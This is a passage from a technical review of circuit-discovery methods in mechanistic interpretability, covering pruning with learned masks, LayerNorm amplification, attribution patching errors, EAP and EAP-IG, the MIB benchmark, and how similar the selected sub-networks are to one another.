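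In both cases, what the unit responds to changes, not just how strongly it responds. Drori picked these cases as illustrations and does not report what share of a circuit's units change this way.

### One hundred runs of the same search

The fourth test was whether the circuits behave like the model on slightly different prompts. For the indirect object task, Drori pruned only on prompts in which the two names had opposite genders, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged". Two rules give the right answer on all such prompts: using the pronoun that matches the first name, or using the one that does not match the second.

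The rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. After "when leo went to the shop, samuel urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". The intact model was right 89% of the time on opposite-gender prompts and 81% on same-gender prompts, so it must rely mainly on the first rule.

Drori ran the pruning 100 times, each time with a different random starting mask and order of examples, and kept the 77 runs that reached a low enough loss. On same-gender prompts, many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero because they followed the second rule. Other runs with the same settings produced circuits that followed the first, so the explanation of the model a researcher would get depended only on chance.

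The model may use the second rule to some extent. Its accuracy was eight percentage points lower on same-gender prompts, which is consistent with the second name having a weak influence on its answers. Pruning may have turned that influence into the circuit's whole mechanism. Even then, the circuit would be misleading, because it would make a minor tendency look like the model's method.

Including same-gender prompts in the search would have excluded the second rule, but the researcher has to notice the ambiguity first, and that is harder in most tasks. Matching the model's answers instead of the correct ones would not have excluded the second rule, because both rules give the model's usual answer on opposite-gender prompts. Matching the model's answers does prevent a related error. Zhang (2026) points out in *Sparse but Not Simpler* that a search aimed at the correct labels rewards a circuit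 for correcting the model's mistakes.

### How LayerNorm amplifies the remaining units

So few units can produce a confident answer partly because LayerNorm divides the residual stream by its overall size. Gao and colleagues use a simplified version that divides without first subtracting the average.

Suppose the stream holds two numbers. The first raises the logit of the right word, and twelve units each add 0.5 to this number, for a total of 6. The second is unrelated to the task, and other units bring it to 8. The length of the stream is √(6² + 8²) = 10. If LayerNorm divides by this length, the stream becomes (0.6, 0.8).

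Suppose that pruning keeps one of the twelve units and sets everything else to zero. The stream is (0.5, 0) and its length is 0.5, so LayerNorm turns it into (1, 0). This one unit now gives a stronger signal for the right word than all twelve gave in the intact model, although its own output has not changed. If LayerNorm had divided by the original length of 10, the signal would have been only 0.05 and the circuit would have failed.

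Drori found that the residual stream entering the final LayerNorm was smaller in pruned models. When he made the pruned model divide by the intact model's values, circuits needed many more units to reach the same loss. Amplification by LayerNorm therefore explains much of why the circuits are so small.

This does not explain all of the circuits' faults. When given the intact model's values, circuits from the larger of two weight-sparse models did better on same-gender prompts, but circuits from the smaller one did worse. Drori tuned the pruning settings only once for each model and task, and warns that lucky or unlucky settings may explain the difference.

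Zero ablation should make the amplification worse than mean ablation does, because it deletes even the constant part of each removed unit's output. Mean ablation leaves that part in the stream, which keeps the divisor larger. The effect also occurs with mean ablation, however. Zhang used mean ablation to find circuits in vision transformers, which classify images, and had to prevent LayerNorm from dividing by less than it does in the full model.

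Zhang wanted to know whether a vision transformer has simpler circuits after most of its weights have been pruned away, and the limit on LayerNorm changed the answer. Without the limit, the pruned models' circuits looked smaller than the original model's. With the limit, and when all circuits matched their models equally well, the four main pruned models had slightly larger circuits. The original model's circuits contained 15.0% of its units on average, and those of the pruned models contained between 0.57 and 0.84 percentage points more.

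### Removals whose errors cancel

A search over many units can also combine removals that would each be harmful alone. A comment on Drori's post describes this as a general risk of pruning a large network by zero or mean ablation.

Suppose a model's logit for "she" minus its logit for "he" is +2 after a female name and −2 after a male name. Unit p adds 3 to this difference after every name, and unit q subtracts 3. Removing only p changes the two values to −1 and −5, so the model answers "he" after female names. Removing only q changes them to +5 and +1, so the model answers "she" after male names. Each unit is therefore necessary in the full model, but removing both leaves the values at +2 and −2, so a pruning search that considers only the number of units and the loss will drop both.

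In this example the circuit at least keeps the part that tells the names apart. A search with more units to choose from can also produce a behaviour that the intact model lacks. The two answers in the nonsense task are "when" and "is", and the table shows how four units might affect the logit of "when" minus the logit of "is".

| Units present | After a female name | After a male name |
|---|---|---|
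| a | +4 | +1 |
| b | −3 | −3 |
| c | −2 | +1 |
| d | +1 | +1 |
| All four | 0 | 0 |
| a and b only | +1 | −2 |

The intact model gives the two words equal probability. With only units a and b left, it gives "when" a higher probability after female names and "is" a higher probability after male names, as the nonsense task requires. The search only removed the two units that offset a and b, and the outputs of a and b are unchanged.

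Real models offer far more combinations. There are about 2 × 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 units out of 1,000, and the pronoun task, with ten names and two answers, sets very few conditions for the circuit to satisfy. More varied prompts make accidental solutions rarer, because the errors must then cancel on every kind of prompt.

Gao and colleagues considered whether ablation might make a circuit look better than it is. They defend mean ablation by arguing that pushing a model into unusual states should harm its performance much more often than help it. This is plausible for ablations chosen without regard to their results, but pruning chooses ablations by their results, so it can find the rare ones that help. If only one in 10⁴⁰ sets of 30 units solved the task by accident, there would still be about 10¹⁷ such sets among 1,000 units.

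Each of these mechanisms can produce an unfaithful circuit, but Drori did not establish which of them produced the nonsense circuit. They can also work together, as when cancellation leaves a faint signal of the right sign and LayerNorm amplifies it.

### Masks on networks with random weights

A mask can make a network perform well even if the network's weights are never trained. Ramanujan and colleagues reported in 2020 that a network with random weights contains sub-networks that perform well on image tasks. They found these sub-networks by training only the mask.

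This raises a doubt about every study in which researchers learn a mask and then credit the network with what the sub-network can do. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) tested whether the doubt applied to their own work. They had trained networks to find the odd one out among four images or sentences. In one task, three of the images showed a shape that was both inside another shape and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. They wanted to know whether a network handles "inside" and "touching" in separate parts.

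A mask learned over the trained weights kept a sub-network for "inside", which was checked with two tests. In the first, the sub-network should do better on problems that depend on "inside" than on problems that depend on "touching". In the second, the network without that sub-network should do better on the "touching" problems. Many of the trained networks passed both tests.

As a control, Lepori and colleagues repeated the mask training on networks with random weights. They again found sub-networks that could do one part of the task and not the other, so passing the first test is not evidence of what a network has learned. But in the second test, removing the sub-network from a random ResNet50, an image classifier, left performance at chance on every task. In a small random language model, removing it often produced the reverse of the expected pattern.

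Most of the original results therefore held up against the random-network control. For three of them, including one about the number of shapes, the pattern in trained networks was not significantly different from the pattern in random ones. The comparison also somewhat favours the trained networks, because Lepori and colleagues chose the settings for mask training partly by how well trained networks did on the second test, and reused those settings for the random networks.

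The result does not transfer directly to the circuits of Gao and colleagues. The ResNet50 masks keep or remove each of 19 to 28 million weights separately, which gives the search much more freedom than masks over whole units do. Drori cites the work on random networks as a reason for suspicion but reports no test on random weights. His nearest equivalent is the nonsense task, which also requires something that the model did not learn.

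### Evidence from the unpruned model

Gao and colleagues' circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Removing a circuit did slightly more damage when the circuit was larger and better at the task. A circuit made only of units the model does not use would fail this test of necessity.

The test is less informative about what the units do. In the pronoun circuit with even attention, removing the value units would probably harm the intact model too. The circuit would then count as necessary even though it doesn't show how the head finds the name. A unit can be important for a task and still have a different role in the pruned model than in the intact one.

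Drori also checked whether the circuits contained the units that matter most in the intact model. He ranked the model's units by how much the task loss rose when he removed each one, then looked for the top 20 or so in each circuit. Every circuit he examined lacked many of them. He gives this result little weight, because the missing units often had activations with no apparent meaning and may only have kept the model in its normal range, much as a constant would.

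The best evidence for the circuits of Gao and colleagues is a prediction about the unpruned model. One of their tasks is to close a Python list with one bracket if it is flat and two if it is nested. According to their reading of the circuit, the model does this in three steps:

1. Certain channels become active at every opening bracket.
2. An attention head in layer 2 averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and the model treats the average as the depth of nesting.
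3. A head in layer 4 compares the average with a threshold and calls for two brackets if it is high enough.

Averaging is an unreliable way to count brackets because the result also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens average 0.1, and one averages 0.05. But two among 40 tokens also average 0.05, so the circuit should treat a long nested list like a short flat one and close it with one bracket. Gao and colleagues tested this on the unpruned model, and it did close long nested lists with a single bracket. The failures correlated with the activation of the channel that holds the average. They also predicted that unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list would raise the average, and such a comment did make the model close the list with two brackets.

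These tests avoid the main weakness of the pruning objective because they use the intact model and inputs unlike those in the search. The circuit that followed the wrong pronoun rule would have failed a test of this kind. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes, which makes the finding more useful but also means that the mistakes alone do not identify this circuit. Their link to one channel's activation connects them to it.

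Gao and colleagues made a similar check on their circuit for closing strings, in which one attention query appears to have the same value whatever the input. They fixed the query at a constant in the model and measured the loss on general training text. The loss rose less than a fifth as much as when they set the query to zero, so treating it as a constant is a fair description of the model.

The evidence covers few circuits, however. Gao and colleagues interpreted three by hand, which they chose because they looked simple. In the bracket circuit, they also removed some redundant parts and rescaled two activations to compensate. They did not similarly check what the units do in the other circuits from the comparison of sparse and ordinary models. They write that their circuits are not fully faithful by the strictest standards.

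Their paper appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, a few months after Drori's post. The conference abstract is unchanged and still describes the validation as having "considerable rigor". Neither the abstract nor the accompanying summary for general readers addresses the criticism.

Drori is criticizing the pruning algorithm, not training with sparse weights, which his results neither support nor undermine. He also regrets switching to zero ablation to get smaller circuits, since mean ablation might have given more faithful ones, though with about 100 units for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she". He thinks the next thing to find out is whether weight-sparse models would keep their advantage if the search also required faithfulness.

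## When high-scoring units do not make a working sub-network

Contribution scores avoid dead neurons and take little compute, but a sub-network made of the highest-scoring units often cannot produce the output. Sometimes this is because a score is a poor estimate of a unit's effect, but it can also happen when every score is correct.

### A straight line for a curved effect

Attribution patching estimates a unit's effect by extending the slope at its normal activation all the way to the replacement value. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two positions, and the first has an attention score 5 higher than the second. Softmax then gives the first position 99.3% of the attention. If a query from the altered prompt makes the two scores equal, the share falls to 50%. But the slope at the starting point is 0.0066, so the estimated fall is 5 × 0.0066, or 3.3 percentage points,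 instead of 49.3. Attribution patching therefore underestimates the query's effect by a factor of about 15.

A curve that flattens causes the opposite error, an overestimate. If replacing a fraction t of an activation changes the output by t − t²/2, the slope at the start is 1, so the estimate for a full replacement is 1, but the true effect is 1/2.

Kramár and colleagues looked for important components that attribution patching had ranked too low in the language model Pythia-12B. Many were queries and keys whose replacement moved a large share of a head's attention, as in the first example. The team also examined the three MLP neurons whose ranks improved most when it corrected for effects that cancel. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, so indirect effects must have cancelled most of the direct ones. The third had no direct effect, so this explanation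 does not apply to it.

Underestimating a unit's contribution to a circuit is usually worse than overestimating it. An overrated unit makes the circuit larger than necessary, and a researcher can find it by patching the top scorers one at a time. But an underrated unit may be left out even though it is the only link between two parts of the circuit.

### Correct scores and a silent output

Suppose the output is

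y = ReLU(s + b₁ + b₂ + … + b₁₀ − 1),

where s has an activation of 1 and each of the ten b units has an activation of 0.1. The sum is 1, so the output is 1. Removing s lowers the output to 0, and removing one b unit lowers it by 0.1. Activation times gradient gives exactly these numbers, 1 and 0.1, so there is no estimation error.

If a researcher keeps only the highest-scoring unit, that unit is s, whose score equals the whole output. Without the other units, the sum is 1 − 1 = 0, so the output is 0. Integrated gradients gives s a score of 0.5 and each b unit 0.05, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

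An ablation effect measures how the output changes when one unit is removed, but producing a sub-network at 98% sparsity means removing 49 of every 50 units at once. The highest-scoring units may have affected the output only because many low-scoring units kept a later neuron above its threshold, and their scores don't show this dependence.

### Units that matter only together

Redundant units can each seem unimportant when removed alone, even if none of them could produce the output by itself. In the attention example, suppose that ten units each add 0.5 to the gap of 5. Removing one leaves a gap of 4.5 and lowers the share of attention by only 0.4 percentage points. The ten separate effects add up to about 4 points, but removing all ten units together lowers the share by 49 points.

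Whether a unit's score is zero also depends on the direction of the test. Researchers can remove one unit from the normal run (noising) or restore one unit in the altered run (denoising). The table gives the effect of each unit in three kinds of two-input gate. In an ADDER gate, here y = (u + v)/2, each input has the same effect whether or not the other is present.

| Gate | Removing one unit | Restoring one unit |
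|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 1/2 | 1/2 |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses these gates to explain why circuit searches miss important mechanisms and return different circuits on different runs. It attributes both faults to OR gates, which standard searches often detect only in part, and proposes combining noising with denoising. This should help because no gate in the table has a zero in both columns.

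Combining the two tests can still fail when there are more than two inputs. For example, suppose an output is 1 if at least two of three units are active, and 0 otherwise. Removing one unit from the normal run leaves two active, so the output stays at 1. Restoring one unit in the altered run makes only that unit active, so the output stays at 0. Every unit scores zero in both tests, although together the units determine the output. The Shapley value would give each unit a third, because it also includes the cases where exactly one of the other units is active.

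### Poor estimates that found the right edges

The first systematic test of edge attribution patching (EAP) gave a mixed result. Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with the true effects of patching each edge in a small transformer that completes Python docstrings, the descriptions programmers attach to functions. The scores and the true effects had an R² of 0.27, meaning that a straight-line fit accounted for 27% of the variation.

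The line of best fit had a slope of 0.53, and Syed and colleagues concluded that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are. But noise alone could explain this slope. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, and an ordinary least-squares line through two equally spread sets of numbers with that correlation would have a slope of 0.52. A check on the outliers gives better evidence of overestimation. The team gradually moved the activations of these edges from their normal to their altered values and found curves that flattened, as in the second example above.

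Yet EAP was good at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand. On two of three tasks, it separated the edges of the circuit found by hand from the rest better than ACDC, which measures each edge's effect directly. On the third task, ACDC with KL divergence did better. For indirect object identification, only six edges outside the circuit found by hand scored above 0.25 or below -0.25.

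These findings are compatible, because recovering a circuit only requires its edges to rank above the others. An edge with a true effect of 2 and an estimated effect of 1 still ranks far above the thousands of edges with scores near zero. But the hand-made circuits are a doubtful standard, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge, and the test did not measure whether the selected edges could do the task.

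### Overlap without faithfulness

In 2024, Hanna and colleagues selected circuits of different sizes in GPT-2 small, replaced the values of all other edges with those from altered prompts, and measured how much of the model's performance remained.

The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-made circuit for indirect object identification had a faithfulness of 0%. The corresponding circuit for the Greater-Than task reached 51%. A component is useful only if its connections are present too, and counting components does not show which connections are missing.

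The team looked for circuits with 1% to 2% of the model's edges that recovered at least 85% of its performance. They tried six tasks and three ways of scoring edges: EAP, their own EAP-IG, and direct patching of every edge. EAP failed most clearly on subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. Its circuits recovered none of the model's performance until they had about 1,000 edges. Many of the heads EAP selected had no incoming edges in the circuit, so the team had to discard them, which left the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits empty. EAP had also given a low score to the edge from the input to the first MLP block, which a faithful circuit needs.

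EAP-IG gave that edge a high score and avoided the failure. It also scored at least 0.2 higher in faithfulness on naming the country of a capital, and did slightly better on Greater-Than. In two larger models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, EAP-IG again did better whenever the methods clearly differed.

EAP-IG was better than EAP at identifying the 50 or so most important edges, and its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the true effects on every task. But its average error was only slightly smaller than EAP's, and across all edges its ranking agreed less well than EAP's with the ranking by true effects. EAP-IG still succeeded because most of the model's edges hardly matter, and a method can find a good circuit even if it ranks those edges badly.

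Direct patching shows which failures remain when there is no estimation error. On indirect object identification, circuits based on true effects quickly passed 0.8 faithfulness, while those from EAP and from EAP-IG with the logit difference levelled off at about 0.6 because of errors in the gradient estimates. On the hardest task, naming the category a word belongs to (such as "gems" for "diamonds"), EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, but neither set of circuits based on direct patching came close. Exact scores for single edges were not enough, as in the example with s and the ten b units. Hanna and colleagues caution that the successful circuit may perform so well partly because it lacks heads that work against the right answer.

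Overlap between circuits for different tasks also did not reliably predict how well one circuit would work on the other's task. The circuits for categories and capitals had a Jaccard similarity of 0.58, measured over components. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.20 on the category task. Jaccard similarity is the same in both directions, so it could not have predicted this difference. The difference probably arose because the category circuit was much larger.

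### Learned masks against the top scorers

If removing units together is the problem, a method that tests them together should do better. Edge Pruning does this by adjusting all its masks at once. Bhaskar and colleagues compared it with EAP on indirect object identification with many templates and found that Edge Pruning's circuits matched the full model much more closely. EAP did no better with 100,000 sentences than with 200, so a shortage of data cannot explain its poor result.

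The measure, KL divergence, somewhat favoured Edge Pruning, which minimises it. But Edge Pruning's circuits also had the largest logit differences, or probability differences on Greater-Than, on all four tasks tested. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that scores for single edges work well enough when a task has only one template or two possible answers, but not on more varied tasks. They compared Edge Pruning with plain EAP but not with EAP-IG, which appeared at about the same time, so part of the gap may come from flaws in EAP that EAP-IG fixes.

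Gao and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2025 with much smaller units. The baseline ranked units by a gradient estimate of their effect on the task loss and kept the highest-ranked ones. For every target loss, the learned masks gave much smaller circuits than the baseline did.

This is the clearest result in support of pruning, but the comparison favoured the learned masks. They were trained to minimise task loss and circuit size, the same two quantities used to compare the methods. The team also tuned the mask search at length for each model and task, whereas a gradient ranking has no learning rate or penalty to tune. The baseline was a simple gradient score, without the intermediate steps that had improved EAP.

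### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Until 2025, each team chose its own tasks, ablations and measures. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One of its two parts compares methods for finding circuits. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, and the tasks are:

- indirect object identification;
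- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits;
- multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, such as the colour of a box that the prompt describes as brown;
- multiple-choice science questions at school level, in an easy and a hard set.

The benchmark uses only combinations of model and task in which the model does the task reasonably well. It keeps part of the test data private so that nobody can tune a method on that part. To test a circuit, it replaces all activations outside the circuit with activations from an altered prompt.

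A method must supply circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to 50%, and the full model is the last point. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share k of the edges, the two metrics are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk.

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher the better a circuit does the task, even if it does it better than the model. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, measures departure from the model in either direction, so 0 is best. CMD is more relevant when a circuit is meant to explain the model. On indirect object identification in Gemma-2, EAP-IG had a CPR of 3.20, which means that its circuits favoured the right name more than three times as strongly as the model did, averaged over all circuit sizes.

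The benchmark also includes a transformer that the researchers trained to implement a known circuit for indirect object identification. Because they knew which edges belonged to the circuit, they used AUC to measure how well the ranking of edges matched it.

The mask-based method was uniform gradient sampling (UGS), which learns the probability that each edge belongs to the circuit. It needs so much memory that Mueller and colleagues could run it only on the known circuit and three of the eleven combinations of model and task. In the table of those results, the first three columns give CMD (lower is better) and the last gives the AUC (higher is better). "Names" stands for indirect object identification. One version of EAP-IG blends the embeddings of the two prompts, and the other blends their activations.

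| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Direct patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, embeddings | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| UGS (learned mask) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

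Averaged over all the combinations, EAP-IG with blended embeddings did best on both metrics. The learned mask was competitive on CMD for indirect object identification but clearly worse on the multiple-choice questions. Its CPR for indirect object identification was 0.97 in GPT-2 small and 0.98 in Qwen-2.5. These scores count as low, since EAP-IG got 1.85 and 1.63, but a circuit that matched the model exactly at every size would score 1.

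Direct patching was best on GPT-2 small and poor elsewhere. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it because it is slow, which may partly explain the poor results. They also point out that it measures each edge separately, so it may not predict what happens when many edges are removed together. However, they note that UGS considers many edges at once and did not come first either.

This ranking seems to contradict the results of Bhaskar and colleagues and Gao and colleagues, partly because CMD gives more weight to large circuits. Circuits with 20% to 100% of the edges account for four-fifths of the integral, and those with up to 2% account for only a fiftieth. If a method's circuits recovered nothing with 2% of the edges or fewer, but matched the model perfectly from 5% upwards, its CMD would be about 0.03, the same as for EAP, EAP-IG and UGS on GPT-2 small. Methods with equal scores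 may therefore differ greatly on the small circuits that people try to interpret. The comparison of EAP with Edge Pruning used circuits with about 3.4% of the edges.

The benchmark also put the learned mask at a disadvantage. Mueller and colleagues ranked edges by their learned probabilities and kept the top-ranked edges at each required size, but a set of edges that works well together at one size need not contain the best smaller set.

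Results also depend on what replaces the ablated activations. Activations from altered prompts gave better circuits than averages did, but Mueller and colleagues expected this because the test uses the same kind of replacement. Using altered prompts can also make circuits look more complete than they are. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found that paired prompts made good scores much easier to get than mean ablation did, but gave unsatisfactory circuits. In one task, a model has to recall whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so replacing one prompt's activations with the other's leaves the name intact, and a circuit can score well without the part of the model that copies the name.

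### Later entries

A public competition in 2025 added eight methods from three teams. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that the entries generally matched or beat the earlier methods, but that no method was best on both CMD and CPR. One team's method, which discarded edges with unstable scores, did especially well on CMD, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 its CMD was 0.45, worse than the 0.09 for plain EAP. Averaging several methods gave the best CPR.

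One entry combined scores and masks by using EAP-IG's scores as starting values for Edge Pruning, which learns a mask. On the three combinations in the table, it reached a CMD of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.07, matching EAP-IG with blended embeddings and doing much better than UGS on multiple choice. The weak result for learned masks in the original benchmark was therefore partly due to the particular mask method used. Arad and colleagues did not compare running times, and the teams left many combinations of model and task untried.

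### What a smaller circuit can show

The comparison by Gao and colleagues is strong evidence for using learned masks to find the smallest part of a model that still does a task, but it doesn't show that learned masks are better at finding what the model uses.

Suppose a model computes an answer along three redundant routes of ten units each. A mask that keeps one route gives the right output with 10 units. A method that lists every unit the model used needs 30 units for the same output, so it loses a comparison on number of units by a factor of three because it includes all three routes.

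Comparing circuits by size at equal loss can also favor a circuit that does something the model does not do. Learned masks found a small circuit even for Drori's nonsense task. A ranking by contribution might well have found no circuit with an equally low loss. It would then have scored worse than the learned masks, even though finding no such circuit would have been closer to the truth about the model.

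But some failures are errors in the scores themselves. On subject–verb agreement, EAP gave too low a score to an edge that direct patching identified as important in the intact model. In the example with s and the ten b units, by contrast, the scores described the intact network correctly, and the mistake was to expect the top-scoring unit to work alone. Either problem can lead to a low faithfulness score, so a researcher needs the true effects of single edges to tell them apart.

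The difficulty remains when a circuit has to match the full model's output instead of the right answer. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that even a circuit whose outputs match perfectly can misrepresent the model's computation.

Models with known circuits allow a more direct comparison, but few exist. Edge Pruning perfectly recovered the circuits of two small transformers compiled from known programs. On the benchmark's trained model, the learned mask had an AUC of 0.74, which was within the range of the gradient methods but below the best of them, which had 0.81. The two results come from different mask methods, models and forms of ablation. Both also come from networks built or trained to contain one particular circuit. Such networks may lack the redundancy that makes it difficult to choose between scores and masks in ordinary models.

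## How far the selected sub-networks differ

Two searches for the part of a model that produces one behaviour usually return different sub-networks when they use different methods, and often do even when they use the same method with different random seeds. The number of units that two sub-networks share is easy to misread. Two sub-networks with little overlap may do a task equally well, and an overlap that looks high may be no more than two random selections would give.

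### Jaccard similarity and its chance level

The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of units in both sub-networks divided by the number in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The Jaccard similarity J of two sub-networks is the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges that belong to at least one of them. It is 1 for identical sub-networks and 0 for sub-networks with no edges in common. If two sub-networks of 100 edges share 50, they have 150 distinct edges between them, and J is 50/150, or 0.33. If two sub-networks of equal size have a J of 0.5, each shares two-thirds of its edges with the other.

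A difference in size alone lowers the similarity score. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) searched for circuits in a transformer that turns tables of numbers into formulas. For the token "log", mean ablation with a test based on logits gave a circuit of 47 components, while activations from altered inputs with a test based on accuracy gave one of 84. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their similarity would be only 47/84, or 0.56.

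Chance gives some overlap too. If two random sub-networks each hold a share p of a network's units, a share p² belongs to both and 2p − p² belongs to at least one, so the expected similarity is about

p / (2 − p).

The similarity expected by chance is about 0.05 at 90% sparsity and 0.33 at 50% sparsity. A similarity of 0.3 is therefore slightly below chance for sub-networks that keep half the units, but about 60 times chance for circuits that keep 1% of the edges.

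The formula assumes that every unit is a candidate, but chance overlap can be very high when a method chooses from a short list. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. Some models were ordinary, and others had 75% of their weights fixed at zero. Sheng and Fu ran the same circuit search twice on each model, grouped the connections by features such as layer and type of component, and compared the ten highest-scoring groups from each run.

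The similarity was between 0.78 and 0.80 for both kinds of model. For the ordinary model, random choices of the same size would have given about 0.6, so the search was clearly repeatable. For the sparse model, random choices would have given 0.75 to 0.77, and only one of the 36 comparisons was significantly above its baseline at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce. The baseline is this high because there are few groups to choose from. With only 12 groups, for example, any two choices of ten have at least eight in common, and random choices have an average similarity of 0.72. The two runs' rankings of the groups did agree much better than chance, so the searches were more repeatable than the top-ten lists could show.

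Sheng and Fu also found a similarity that came mostly from how their software broke ties. The ten highest-scoring attention heads in an ordinary model and those in a sparse one had a similarity of 0.67. But many of the 1,024 heads in each model had the same score, and the software broke ties in list order, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the similarity fell to 0.03.

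### Pathways in VGG-16

Khakzar and colleagues used Jaccard similarity to compare the pathways that different methods select in VGG-16 at 90% sparsity, both over the whole network and layer by layer. Among the pruning methods, only Distillation Guided Routing with gates initialized at 1 stayed close to the neurons that the photograph activated.

A chance level of 0.05 is too low for comparing two scoring methods here, because both choose only active neurons. If a photograph activates about 60% of the neurons, a pathway with a tenth of all neurons contains about a sixth of the active ones. Two methods that ranked the active neurons at random would therefore select pathways with a similarity of about 0.09.

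The number of dead neurons in a pruned pathway limits how much it can overlap with a score-based pathway. About 69% of the neurons that pathological greedy pruning selected had been dead, so at most 31% could also be in a score-based pathway, which limits the similarity to about 0.18. For routing with gates started at 1, 8% had been dead, and the limit is about 0.85. Much of the contrast between these two methods follows from the dead-neuron counts, so the overlap adds less independent evidence than it seems to.

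Within a layer, the similarity between two methods' selections depends on how many neurons each method keeps as well as which ones. Khakzar and colleagues rank all the network's neurons in one list, so two methods may keep different numbers of neurons in the same layer. If one keeps 5% of a layer and the other 20%, their similarity there cannot exceed 0.25, even if they rank the layer's neurons identically.

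### ACDC and gradient scores on the same task

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared methods on Pythia, a family of open language models whose training text is public. In their main task, the model had to copy a word. Each prompt consisted of five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and the first five words again, after which the model should produce the target. The researchers ran ACDC, then used EAP and EAP-IG to select circuits of the same size.

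The chance level in the table comes from the formula above. The column for two ACDC runs compares circuits from separate sets of similar words. Accuracy is the share of prompts that a circuit completes correctly.

| Model | Edges kept | Chance overlap | ACDC and EAP-IG | Two ACDC runs | Accuracy, ACDC | Accuracy, EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 30.9% | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 42% | 24% |
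| 160M | 12.3% | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 92% | 15% |
| 410M | 4.4% | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 96% | 9% |
| 1B | 9.1% | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 93% | 6% |
| 1.4B | 2.8% | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 88% | 2% |

Plain EAP overlapped with ACDC to a similar extent, from 0.25 to 0.59. All these values are far above chance, so the methods select many of the same edges. The overlap falls as the models get larger, but so does the chance level. The 1B model is an exception to both trends because its circuits keep a larger share of its edges.

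The last row shows that overlap between circuits is a poor guide to their performance. In the 1.4B model, two ACDC circuits typically share about 56% of their edges, and both do the task well. An EAP-IG circuit shares about 44% of its edges with an ACDC circuit but almost always fails. Across the four larger models, ACDC's circuits kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy.

EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC to reach half of the model's accuracy. The comparison puts EAP-IG at a disadvantage, because Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the highest-scoring edges instead of using the greedy search that Hanna and colleagues developed to give every edge a path to the output.

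### One method, several answers

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) varied details that should not matter and checked whether the circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small stayed the same.

ACDC was run several times, visiting the heads within a layer in a different order each time. The numbering of heads is arbitrary, so no order is better than another. With activations from altered prompts, the circuits averaged 353 edges, with 174 edges appearing in every run and 608 in at least one. With zero ablation, they averaged 2,195 edges, but only 302 appeared in every run and 6,951 in at least one. The ablation method therefore affects the stability of the circuits as well as their size. Even so, the circuits found with altered prompts overlap far more than random ones, since two random circuits of 353 edges would share only about four.

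When Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the prompts, EAP selected different circuits, and their overlap fell as the circuits grew. This suggests that the highest-ranked edges were fairly stable and that the names mainly affected the order of edges with small scores.

Running Edge Pruning with different random seeds produced circuits whose similarity depended on the loss. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every word, the least similar pair had a similarity of 0.34. When they only had to favour the right name over the wrong one, the lowest similarity was 0.06. On a task with Python docstrings, the figures were 0.34 and 0.11. Matching a whole distribution sets many more conditions than choosing between two names, so fewer circuits can satisfy them all. The looser objective also gave smaller circuits, but size explains little of the difference in similarity,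 since even 0.06 is more than ten times the chance level.

Averaging over more prompts should reduce the influence of particular words, but it does not remove the variation. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same set of about 10,000 and ran EAP-IG on each. They attribute part of the variation between the resulting circuits to how EAP-IG computes its scores.

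EAP-IG multiplies the total change in a unit's activation by the average slope over several steps from the altered prompt to the normal one. This gives every step the same weight, although the activation may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in another. Wu and colleagues propose CEAP, which multiplies each slope by the change in activation during that step:

score = Σ (slope at step k) × (change in activation during step k).

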